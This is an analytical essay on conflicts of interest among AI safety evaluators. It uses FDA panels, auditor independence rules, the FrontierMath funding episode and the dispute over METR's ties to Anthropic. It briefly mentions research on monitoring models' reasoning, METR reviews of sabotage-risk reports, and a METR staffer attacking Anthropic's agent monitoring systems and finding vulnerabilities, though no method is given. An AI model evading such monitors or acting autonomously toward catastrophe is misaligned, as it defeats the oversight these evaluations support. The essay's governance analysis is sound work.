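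The best-known evidence on later rewards comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs. Science (2018) examined 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014, and checked the Open Payments database for payments to them from 2013 to 2016. Forty of them had later received more than $10,000 each in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Twenty-six of the 40 had received more than $100,000, including seven who had received more than $1 million. The 17 who received the most got over $26 million in total, 94 per cent of it from companies whose drugs they had reviewed or from those companies' competitors.

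The FDA's check could not have found these payments because they had not been made yet. The agency required advisers to name any "prospective employer" but did not ask about payments they expected. The European Medicines Agency, which was stricter about existing ties, had no policy on later payments either.

These figures don't show that companies rewarded advisers for their votes. Much of the money was for research and never reached the doctors personally. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who had voted for the heart drug Brilinta, said that more than $1.9 million listed under his name went to Duke University for a study whose data monitoring committee he chaired. The totals also include money from competitors, who might have preferred a vote against the drug. Drug companies and the FDA both look for expertise in an adviser, so a leading specialist could expect offers from industry however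 she voted.

A better test would compare the later income of advisers who voted for a drug with that of similar advisers who voted against it. The Brilinta panel voted seven to one for the drug, which leaves only one adviser in the comparison group. AI assessment would have the same problem, since reviewers usually sign a joint report and few publish a dissent.

*Science* also found earlier ties that a check could have caught. In journal articles published around the time they served, 11 of the 17 highest earners had acknowledged support from competing companies, and five of those 11 had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties. It may have known about them and judged them harmless, but it refused to release one adviser's form and said it couldn't find two others. Later payments often continue an existing relationship,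 so an AI evaluator has good reason to ask reviewers who already consult for a developer about future work.

Full-time staff move to industry too. *Science* cites a 2016 study in *The BMJ* that followed 55 FDA employees who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the industry. That is 58 per cent of those who left but 27 per cent of the whole group, so a count of moves is hard to interpret without the number who stayed.

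There is no known published count of this kind for AI assessment organisations, but individual moves are easy to find in both directions. METR has hired from several developers, while Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni moved the other way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper they led on reading models' written reasoning for signs of danger, gave Korbak's affiliation as the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni's as Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which fired them in autumn 2026, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Nothing suggests that the prospect of these jobs affected their earlier work. The case shows that outsiders can trace such moves from the affiliations on papers, but only after they have happened.

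An assessment organisation could publish each year how many staff left, how many of them joined developers, and how many of those had recently assessed their new employer. With 40 reviewers, the numbers would be too small to show whether lenient reviewers get more jobs, but readers would learn how common such moves are and so how seriously to take the incentive to be lenient. Some organisations might also impose a cooling-off period.

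### Family, friends and housemates

Financial auditing has much more detailed family rules than AI assessment. The main American rule, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to people on the audit team and certain others at the firm. In outline, it treats their personal ties like this:

| Relation to the auditor | May own shares in the client? | May hold a senior accounting or finance job at the client? |
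|---|---|---|
| Spouse, unmarried partner or dependant | No | No |
| Parent, sibling or adult child | Yes, up to 5 per cent and without control | No |
| Close friend or housemate | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The rule for auditors is stricter about money within the auditor's household than outside it, because she would probably share in any gain. It treats a brother who prepares the client's accounts as strictly as a husband who does, since she might want to protect either. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the client's accountants would be the people who run its safety tests and write its risk reports. METR's public summary and Apollo's published norms don't mention relatives.

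Under a general standard, friendship can still disqualify an American auditor if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would not consider her impartial. In 2016 the SEC brought its first cases over close personal relationships between auditors and clients, and Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle them. One of its partners had become friends with a client's finance chief. They stayed at each other's homes, and the partner ran up more than $100,000 in travel and entertainment expenses. The firm noticed the spending but did not properly investigate the friendship behind it. A list of relatives would not have revealed this tie, but the firm's own expense records contained a sign of it.

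Reviewers of AI safety can become friends with a developer's staff without anyone claiming expenses, so the friendship may leave no record. A reviewer and an employee may share a house, or have had the same mentor when they entered the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research as increasingly done by developers and well-funded nonprofits outside the universities, which concentrates much of the field in a few organisations. A training programme's website may list a mentor's name, but a shared lease is normally private, and searching for one would intrude on people who never agreed to be assessed.

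Most forms don't cover these ties either. A question about relatives would miss housemates, and people disagree about who counts as a close friend, so it would help to ask whether the reviewer has lived or gone on holiday with any of the developer's staff in the past three years. A separate question about shared offices would also help, because people who have lunch together every day may not consider themselves friends but would still find it awkward to criticise each other's work.

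Embedded evaluators form new ties after they have declared their existing ones. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This openness is the purpose of embedding, but it also makes friendship more likely. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators permanently station inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is worrying as well as reassuring. In 2009, when the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, one employee told him of seeing supervisors come under a bank's influence within three weeks. This is a single anecdote from another field, but it suggests that an embedded evaluator should update her declaration every few weeks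 instead of once a year. She could also state whether there is anyone at the company whose career she would hesitate to damage.

Asking reviewers to name their friends at a developer can put those friends at risk. Balesni wrote that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it fired him, Korbak and a third colleague, Jasmine Wang, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this. Whoever is right, some employees may now not want their friendships with evaluators recorded. An organisation that collects these names should therefore keep them from the developer, which makes it harder to ask the developer's staff to list their own ties to reviewers.

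### Shared beliefs

Two reviewers without any of these ties may still approach the same risk report with opposite expectations. For example, one may have argued for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while the other believes that rapid development will save millions of lives and that most warnings are exaggerated. Medical ethicists have long disagreed about whether such beliefs are conflicts of interest.

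In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that interests such as a person's convictions and training are not conflicts of interest, and they offer three rules of thumb for telling the difference. First, a person can in principle eliminate a conflict, for example by selling shares, but she can't separate herself from her training or convictions. Second, a conflict pushes judgement in a consistent direction, whereas a scientist who seeks glory may find it on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can reach far beyond one person, as when an industry's money shapes a whole field of research. Bero and Grundy do count personal relationships as conflicts, because people can rearrange their duties to avoid them and predictably help their friends.

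They worry that, in practice, organisations will apply the label "intellectual conflict" selectively. They cite an analysis of FDA panels in which every recusal for such a conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had to step aside for supporting a product. They also describe a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge considered the plaintiff's unpaid experts more biased than the tobacco company's highly paid ones. An AI developer could similarly object to every reviewer who has publicly expressed worry about AI.

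Bero and Grundy would handle beliefs separately from financial conflicts, which go through the usual declaration and recusal. Each candidate writes a statement of her background and views, and whoever assembles the panel looks for contrasting views. The panel later publishes a summary of its members' positions.

In *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017) argue that an interest can conflict with a person's duty whether or not it is hard to remove. A committee member with an illness can't get rid of it, but she still has an interest in whether the committee subsidises a drug for that illness. She could declare the interest, discuss it or give up her vote. Financial and other interests are also hard to separate. A drug company that promotes a doctor as a leading expert gives her both status and income. Similarly,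 an AI researcher known for her warnings may depend on them for speaking invitations and grants.

Opponents of the broader definition also appeal to the law. *Understanding “interests”* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2025) reports the legal scholar Marc Rodwin's argument that current law regulates only financial conflicts. The Ernst & Young cases are a counterexample, since the SEC acted over a friendship and a romance. They don't settle whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest, though, because no audit rule disqualifies someone for a general opinion about business.

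Little evidence exists on how much beliefs distort judgement. In *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026) found only a few observational studies, which vary in quality and which researchers have rarely repeated. According to *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, 64 per cent of guideline authors had an intellectual conflict, most often because they had written a study that the guideline assessed, so a rule that excluded everyone with such a conflict would leave few experts.

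Bero and Grundy's second rule is the most revealing when applied to the two AI reviewers. If a developer claims that its model poses very little risk, the reviewer who fears AI will probably be too strict and the enthusiast too lenient. Their biases are predictable, which supports Wiersma and colleagues. But if a developer claims that its model is too dangerous to release widely, the first reviewer may accept the claim too readily and the enthusiast may demand more proof. Unlike a shareholding, which biases a reviewer towards whatever raises the developer's value, a belief biases her towards a conclusion about AI. The two biases will sometimes favour the same conclusion, so an organisation can't assume that either reviewer is for or against the developer.

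Under Bero and Grundy's approach, both reviewers would state their views and serve, preferably together. Wiersma and colleagues would allow that too, but would also let a manager limit either reviewer's role. The manager should rarely limit a role because of a reviewer's general outlook, since she would have to decide which views count as neutral, and her own would probably seem neutral to her.

A personal stake in the exact question under review is different. Suppose the first reviewer has publicly predicted that models will be able to design a dangerous virus by 2027 and is now grading a test of that ability, or the enthusiast invented the safeguard whose reliability he is assessing. Each has a reputation to protect. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, offers a sensible precedent. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues explain that people writing a Cochrane review may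 not judge the quality of their own studies but can work on the rest of the review. The two AI reviewers could likewise let someone else assess that one test or safeguard and stay on the team.

Such stakes are easier to detect because predictions, papers and open letters are public. Under its rules, *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence already asks for public statements of a clear opinion on the matter under consideration if others could reasonably see them as prejudicial. An AI evaluator could ask for the same and leave out questions about politics or membership of a movement, which would be more intrusive and less informative. EU law also gives special protection to data about political opinions and philosophical beliefs.

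Checking reviewers one at a time can miss a belief that they all hold. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a risk report. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is about 6 per cent. If their judgements all depend on the same assumption, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. The team would then lose most of the benefit of having five people, even if every declaration were complete and no reviewer had a personal stake. A manager can check how likely this is by asking each reviewer, before they discuss the report, to write down how risky they expect the model to be and what evidence would change their mind. If the five answers are nearly the same, she should add someone who disagrees.

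## Conflicts brought to light by outsiders

An assessment organisation has little reason to look hard for a conflict of interest that would disqualify the whole organisation. Journalists, critics and unhappy contributors often have more reason to look. They can't demand declarations or brokerage statements, so they work from public records and what insiders tell them.

### How outsiders search

Outsiders often start with the organisation's own website. METR, for instance, names many of its donors and staff. An outsider can look up each name in tax returns, grant databases, company announcements and public profiles, and follow up any link to a developer.

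Outsiders can find a link between a reviewer and an AI company by comparing two public lists. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the other investors. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants come largely from Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, a charity that Schmidt founded with his wife. The lists don't show whether either man still owns his shares or how much of METR's income came from him.

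Outsiders can also use staff pages this way. METR's page lists Ajeya Cotra, who previously directed grants for AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Such a move suggests that METR and the funder may be close, though it doesn't show that either has influenced the other.

Reporters can also request government documents. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records obtained under American freedom-of-information law to trace how a White House adviser hired staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These laws rarely cover private evaluators, so a request might uncover METR's emails to a government institute but not its emails to Anthropic.

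Publishing an incomplete account sometimes brings out more evidence. After Bak-Coleman published his first article on the AI Evaluator Forum, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence. Five days after the first article, he published a second that listed gaps in the standard, including that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Outsiders have to search for those stakes partly because the standard doesn't require evaluators to report them.

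### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses to test models. It measures capability rather than safety, but it provides the clearest case in AI of an outside contributor revealing a hidden conflict of interest. Epoch hired mathematicians to write the problems and required them to keep their work secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. It told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but not that the company was OpenAI, which was also receiving the problems.

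| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch publishes FrontierMath. The accompanying paper does not mention OpenAI. |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model and reports a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. A new version of Epoch's paper thanks OpenAI for its support. |
| 18 January 2025 | A contractor writes on the online forum LessWrong that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that many contributors did not know. |
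| 19 January 2025 | Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, has by now replied that Epoch made a mistake and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier. |
| 23 January 2025 | Epoch states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. |
| April 2025 | Epoch tests the public version of o3 and reports a score of about 10 per cent. |

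The contractor, who used the name Meemi, knew what Epoch had told contributors and could see from the paper's public version history that the first four versions did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, published on the day of the o3 announcement, added an acknowledgment of OpenAI. Meemi guessed that an agreement had prevented Epoch from mentioning OpenAI until then, and Besiroglu confirmed this.

Carina Hong, a mathematician at Stanford, then asked contributors and reported that six who had done significant work on the benchmark were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

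OpenAI's access to the problems could affect the results even if it never trained a model on them. A developer that can see a test can measure its progress every week and choose methods that raise its score, while its competitors have to guess what the test contains. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but this agreement was only verbal.

Epoch's main safeguard was the holdout set, which contained problems OpenAI had not seen. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on equally hard holdout problems, that would suggest access had inflated the score. Besiroglu wrote in his reply as if the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. This discrepancy shows why an organisation's first explanation also needs checking after a conflict of interest is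 discovered.

The fall from 25 to 10 per cent is weak evidence that OpenAI misused its access. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 and may have let it use more computing power. The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's case and 290 in Epoch's. Any of these differences could have lowered the score.

Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have insisted on a contract that let it be open with its contributors. He promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying for their work and who would have access to it. Epoch also began to disclose OpenAI's funding and access alongside FrontierMath results, so readers can now take both into account.

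This discovery depended heavily on OpenAI. No outsider is known to have found the funding while the contract kept it secret. The contractor drew attention to it four weeks after OpenAI let Epoch acknowledge it in one sentence of a long paper. If the contract had never allowed that sentence, contributors might still not know who paid them.

### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers admit embedded evaluators, such as METR. Two days later Kevin Bass, a Substack author, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) claimed that METR's funding depended on the rising value of Anthropic shares, making it in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which did not check whether the claims were true. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de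 METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) also reports criticism from David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration.

Many of the personal ties involve Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and he now works at Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and lived in the same house as Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team became METR.

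Critics could find all of this without secret documents. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* criticises the company for being evasive about its easily verified connections to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this funding.

The table sets out the main claims. Some of the replies predate the dispute.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply | What remains unverified |
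|---|---|---|---|
| METR's staff are too close to developers' staff | METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies | METR disclosed this itself | Which people and companies, and whether those people review Anthropic |
| METR shares offices with developers' staff | METR disclosed that it works at Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of them | METR disclosed this itself | How many work for Anthropic, and how often they meet METR's reviewers |
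| Marriage and a shared house link METR's early funder and parent body to Anthropic | Karnofsky's marriage, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure | The funder disclosed the engagement and the house at the time | Whether these ties have affected any METR review |
| Karnofsky's organisation funded METR's parent body | Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022 | METR has been separate from ARC since December 2023 | How much went to the evaluations team |
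| Coefficient Giving still funds METR indirectly | Gyges traces $10 million to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded | No known reply | Whether anybody at Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR |
| METR depends on Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic | Moskovitz says the shares are in his foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive says they did not literally go to Coefficient Giving | How much of METR's income comes from that foundation |
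| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Anthropic provides free tokens | METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies | The value of the tokens |

Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure and makes the fullest case against the organisation in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* In replies reported by Protos, Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving answer the charge of personal profit, but not the charge that a charity holding Anthropic shares can give away more money when the shares rise.

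Bass's figures are not well supported. He put the stake at more than $7.7 billion, but Forbes's upper limit for the stake would be worth $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, so he presented the highest possible value as a minimum. He also claimed that the stake made up most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. If the foundation held $7.7 billion on top of the $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax return, the stake would be 43 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher or lower, because the return is out of date and may already include the stake.

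METR's exposure to Anthropic through the RAND money can be roughly estimated. Suppose the $10 million was part of the $71 million that METR raised in six months, all $10 million came from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving, and 43 per cent of Good Ventures' assets were in Anthropic. The $10 million would be 14 per cent of the money raised, and 43 per cent of that share is about 6 per cent. Tallinn's and Schmidt's contributions could add to this, but the amounts are not public. A 6 per cent exposure should be disclosed, but it does not make METR financially dependent on Anthropic in the way that Bass claimed.

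A more direct tie appears in Anthropic's own announcements. In September 2023 the company named Christiano a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. At the time, METR's team was still part of ARC, which Christiano ran. The overlap ended when the team left ARC that December, and Christiano left the trust in 2024. The overlap has little bearing on METR's work in 2026, but anyone judging the team's assessments from late 2023 would have needed to know about it.

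### Whether METR can be independent

Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the test that the law applies to accountants. An auditor who has lived with or dated the people she audits would generally have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose managers have such a history with the client's managers. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to recuse itself as an organisation. The main evidence is METR's own disclosure, and the argument does not depend on anyone owning shares.

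The concern about impartiality is strongest for individual reviewers. If a METR reviewer shares an office and a social circle with the Anthropic staff whose risk report she is judging, a reasonable outsider might well doubt her impartiality. Such doubt can be enough to disqualify an American auditor. METR's disclosure does not show whether any reviewer is in that position.

The case for disqualifying the whole organisation is weaker. Karnofsky's marriage connects Anthropic to a former head of a funder, and the shared house connects it to the founder of a former parent body. These links would exist even if neither man had any say over METR's reviews. Gyges also suspects that Coefficient Giving funded the RAND programme on the understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

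Gyges has other objections that would remain even if METR had no ties. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's small staff and its dependence on Anthropic for access seriously limit what it can check, and that dependence is also a conflict of interest.

METR's defenders can point out that METR itself disclosed the social ties and shared offices, so readers can allow for them. METR also has no fee to lose, and the October access agreement reported by CNA lets it criticise Anthropic without the company's approval.

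Hiring from the same circles as the developers also has a practical defence. Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained their models. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work for a developer, and has to compete with developers to hire them. A rule excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic would remove many of the people best able to find mistakes in the company's safety arguments.

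The disclosure is incomplete, however. "Strong social ties" could mean that one engineer plays football with someone at Google, or that the leader of an Anthropic review is married to one of the report's authors. Readers would judge these very differently. METR could protect its staff's privacy and still state in each review how many reviewers have a close tie to the developer, and whether any of those ties is to someone who wrote the report.

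Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the results. This would be a good way to fill in the unknowns in the table, because the firm could see the names and grant agreements that outsiders can't. METR would have to choose the firm carefully, since Deloitte and PwC are among Anthropic's business partners.

Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's statement that it had piloted only "informal" evaluation procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and did not yet have the formal arrangements it thought necessary. METR made that statement years before Amodei's proposal, so it doesn't answer the accusation, but it is some evidence that METR does not habitually exaggerate its authority.

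### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews sometimes disagree with Anthropic, so its ties to the company do not make criticism impossible. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed with Anthropic that two of its models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The May 2026 review found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate. METR published two versions of this review because Anthropic planned to change its report. METR recommends the original version, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. The updated version takes the planned changes into account, but METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

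METR has also tested Anthropic's safeguards directly. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The October 2026 review was more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises it as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk is low. Such a finding harms a developer much less than a finding that its model is dangerous, because the developer can improve its argument and still release the model. A reviewer who wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic while appearing independent might write this kind of review, but so might an unbiased reviewer who thought that the risk was low and the argument poor.

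The May review is good evidence against the claim that METR has too much to lose to criticise Anthropic. It appeared four months before the dispute, so METR did not write it to answer Bass or Gyges. The later reviews are weaker evidence of independence because by then METR knew that critics were looking for signs of leniency.

None of this shows how METR would have judged the reports without its ties. Five reviews are too few to reveal a moderate bias. An unbiased reviewer who tends to reject half of such reports would still reject at most one of the five about 19 per cent of the time, so four favourable reviews could be luck. Reviewers also depend on what the developer shows them. For its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used public evidence and its own measurements, but also non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied.

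A better test would be to give the same risk report to METR and to reviewers with no ties to Anthropic, and have both groups record their judgements before comparing them. If METR were consistently more lenient over many reports, its ties would be a plausible explanation, though differences in expertise could produce the same result.

Bass argues that METR gains both when Anthropic prospers and when people fear AI. Either a favourable or an alarming review would fit this theory, so it can't be tested by reading METR's reviews. Gyges's narrower claim about social ties could be tested by finding out who the reviewers' friends are.

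### What public records miss

Outsiders find ties that leave public traces, and these are not always the ties most likely to affect an assessment. A company president's marriage is much easier to discover than a reviewer's friendship with someone who wrote a risk report. Contracts can also be hidden, as FrontierMath's contributors found out.

The records on Anthropic are about to improve. Mowshowitz reports that the company has filed an S-1, the document American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. The S-1 must name anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of the company's shares, so it would not reveal a holding of 0.8 per cent. It must also disclose payments above $120,000 to close relatives of directors and senior executives, which should cover Karnofsky's salary if he earns more than that. Good Ventures' tax return already names its listed stocks, so any Anthropic shares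 the foundation holds should eventually appear there once they trade publicly.

Outsiders mostly look for conflicts at prominent organisations. METR's funding had been largely public for years, but the viral post appeared only after Amodei had named METR in his proposal. Four days later Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture for embedded evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) drew attention to that payment, a far more direct tie than a grant that passes through RAND. A small contractor that tests models for a developer might have worse conflicts than METR or Accenture and never attract a journalist's attention.

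Politics also affects who gets investigated. Sacks served an administration that had clashed with Anthropic, and the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, examined the hiring of a Democratic president's adviser. Their motives don't make the facts wrong, and Mother Jones, on the left, has made similar criticisms of OpenAI's assessors. But readers who have seen more reports of conflicts among Anthropic's evaluators than among OpenAI's can't conclude that Anthropic's have more, because investigators may only have searched longer for them.

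Counting links between organisations exaggerates conflicts of interest in a small field. If every organisation has ties to ten others, a three-step search can follow up to 1,000 paths, enough to connect almost any evaluator to almost any developer. The path from METR through RAND and Coefficient Giving to Moskovitz's Anthropic shares has four steps. A diagram of it looks much the same whether $10,000 or $10 million passed along it, and whether or not the people involved have ever met.

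Critics could guard against this by searching for ties at several evaluators, using the same records and the same number of steps for each, and publishing every result. If an evaluator that nobody suspects had as many links to Anthropic as METR does, the number of links alone would be a poor reason to distrust METR. Bak-Coleman's map of a dozen organisations is closer to this method than Bass's post, which started from Anthropic and looked for everything connected to it.

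The outsiders have ties of their own. Transformer, an AI news outlet, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), and promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. Its reporters may not directly cover an AI company that employs their spouse, and staff may not own individual shares in companies they cover. But Transformer says it will not disclose friendships, so a journalist investigating whether METR's reviewers are too friendly with Anthropic could also have friends at the company without readers knowing.

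## From a signal to a decision

Once somebody has confirmed a tie between a reviewer and a developer, the assessment organisation has to decide what to do about it. The search would be pointless if it never led to a removal, but removing everyone with a tie would leave too few people to do the work. The decision should depend on how strongly the tie could sway the reviewer, how much she could sway the assessment, and whether anyone could replace her.

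### Whether a tie matters

The size of a financial interest is the easiest factor to turn into a rule. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) describes FDA guidance that automatically excluded advisers whose investments in an affected company exceeded $100,000 or 15 per cent of their net worth. The two limits exclude different people. A junior reviewer with $30,000 of her $60,000 savings in a developer's shares is under the first limit but over the second. A colleague worth $10 million who holds $120,000 of the same shares exceeds only the first, but the junior reviewer has more to fear from a fall in the price.

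Disclosure thresholds set as a percentage of a company's ownership suit AI badly. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes two American research funders that made scientists disclose yearly income of $10,000 or a 5 per cent stake in a related company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth more than $45 billion.

The organisation should also consider how close the tie is. A husband's salary from the developer matters more than a cousin's because it helps to pay the reviewer's rent. A friend at the developer matters more if the reviewer would have to criticise the friend's work than if the friend does an unrelated job.

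Old ties usually matter less than recent ones, but the organisation has to date each tie separately. A reviewer who left the developer four years ago but kept her shares still has a current financial tie to it.

A reviewer has much more influence on the result if she leads the team than if she runs a test with fixed questions and scoring. Conflict-of-interest rules sometimes miss people whose influence is less obvious. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' ties than to those of its scientific advisers. An organization that evaluates AI could similarly overlook the ties of an outside expert who comments on a draft.

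How serious a conflict is doesn't depend on whether a substitute exists. One of the FDA's tests for a waiver, which lets an adviser take part despite a conflict, was whether the agency's need for her outweighed the conflict. Her expertise may justify keeping her, but it doesn't reduce the value of any shares that create the conflict. An organisation should therefore record how serious the conflict is before it looks for a replacement, because otherwise a manager who badly needs a specialist will be tempted to call it trivial.

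Excluding reviewers with conflicts can leave a panel without the expertise it needs. Lurie and colleagues mention an FDA meeting on whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, which no cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. They also found that in seven of 16 committees, members with declared conflicts made up no more than 20 per cent of appearances. This suggests that careful recruiting can help, though some of those committees may cover fields with less industry money.

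A default rule helps when the factors support different decisions. Under the Association of American Medical Colleges' "rebuttable presumption," researchers with financial ties to a clinical trial's sponsor may not lead the trial unless somebody shows that the benefits outweigh the risks. An AI evaluator could adopt the same default for serious conflicts, so that whoever wants to keep the reviewer has to justify doing so.

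### Screening 200 candidates

Any threshold for flagging reviewers is a trade-off between missed conflicts and false alarms. Suppose an organisation screens 200 candidate reviewers, of whom 40 have a serious conflict. Its check finds 60 per cent of these conflicts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 160 people. It therefore flags 24 people correctly and 16 wrongly.

The organisation could lower its threshold, for example by flagging joint papers from the past five years instead of the past two. Suppose that the check then finds 80 per cent of the conflicts but wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others:

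| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Flagged correctly | 24 | 32 |
| Flagged wrongly | 16 | 48 |
| People cleared | 160 | 120 |
| Cleared despite a serious conflict | 16 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 40% |
| Share of cleared people with a conflict | 10% | 6.7% |

Even at the high threshold, the check cuts the share of conflicted people in the pool from 20 to 10 per cent. The low threshold finds eight more conflicts but also raises 32 more false alarms, or four for each extra conflict. If every flag leads to recusal, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only when missing a conflict does more than four times as much harm as losing a reviewer who has none.

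False alarms do more harm when qualified reviewers are scarce. Suppose that 20 of the candidates are biosecurity specialists, ten of them with a serious conflict, and that the organisation needs 12 specialists this year. At the same rates, the high threshold would clear 13 specialists, including four with a conflict. The low threshold would clear nine, including two with a conflict, which is three fewer than the organisation needs. It would then have to cancel work, use weaker reviewers or bring back some of the people it had flagged.

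One way around this is to use a low threshold for asking questions and a high one for recusal. If each inquiry takes two hours, looking into 80 flags instead of 40 takes another 80 hours, which is a smaller loss than three specialists. The inquiries would clear many of the wrongly flagged people, but not all, because a reviewer may be unable to prove that she barely knows a co-author.

These rates are invented. An evaluator would have to measure its own, with separate rates for experienced specialists, who probably trigger more false alarms than other reviewers.

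### What each response removes

An organisation that confirms a serious conflict can respond in several ways, and most of them remove only part of it.

| Response | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The reviewer's own judgement | Her colleagues' and employer's ties, and anything she tells the team informally |
| Selling shares | Her gain if the price rises | Friendships, loyalty and hopes of a job |
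| Cooling-off period | The most recent loyalties, and an immediate move to the developer | Shares, lasting friendships, and jobs after the period ends |
| Limited role | Her judgement on the work closest to the tie | Her influence on colleagues who do that work |
| Second reviewer | Reliance on one conflicted person | The first reviewer's bias, and any tie that both share |
| Waiver with publication | Secrecy | The entire conflict |

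Recusal is the strongest remedy, but a recused reviewer can still influence colleagues. The FDA recused one committee member because he had invented a competing product, yet he spoke at the public session of the same meeting. He disclosed his interest, but he could still try to persuade the committee. An organization that evaluates AI should therefore also keep a recused reviewer out of the project's meetings and away from its drafts.

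The FDA rarely recused committee members. Lurie and colleagues counted 22 recusals at 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004, about 1 per cent of members' appearances, and found reasons for only four in the transcripts. Unless an organisation gives its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it treats similar ties alike.

Selling the shares works well when they are the only problem and the reviewer can sell them. She should sell before she sees any results, because selling based on an unpublished assessment could be insider trading. If the shares are in a private company that doesn't let her sell, the organisation needs another response.

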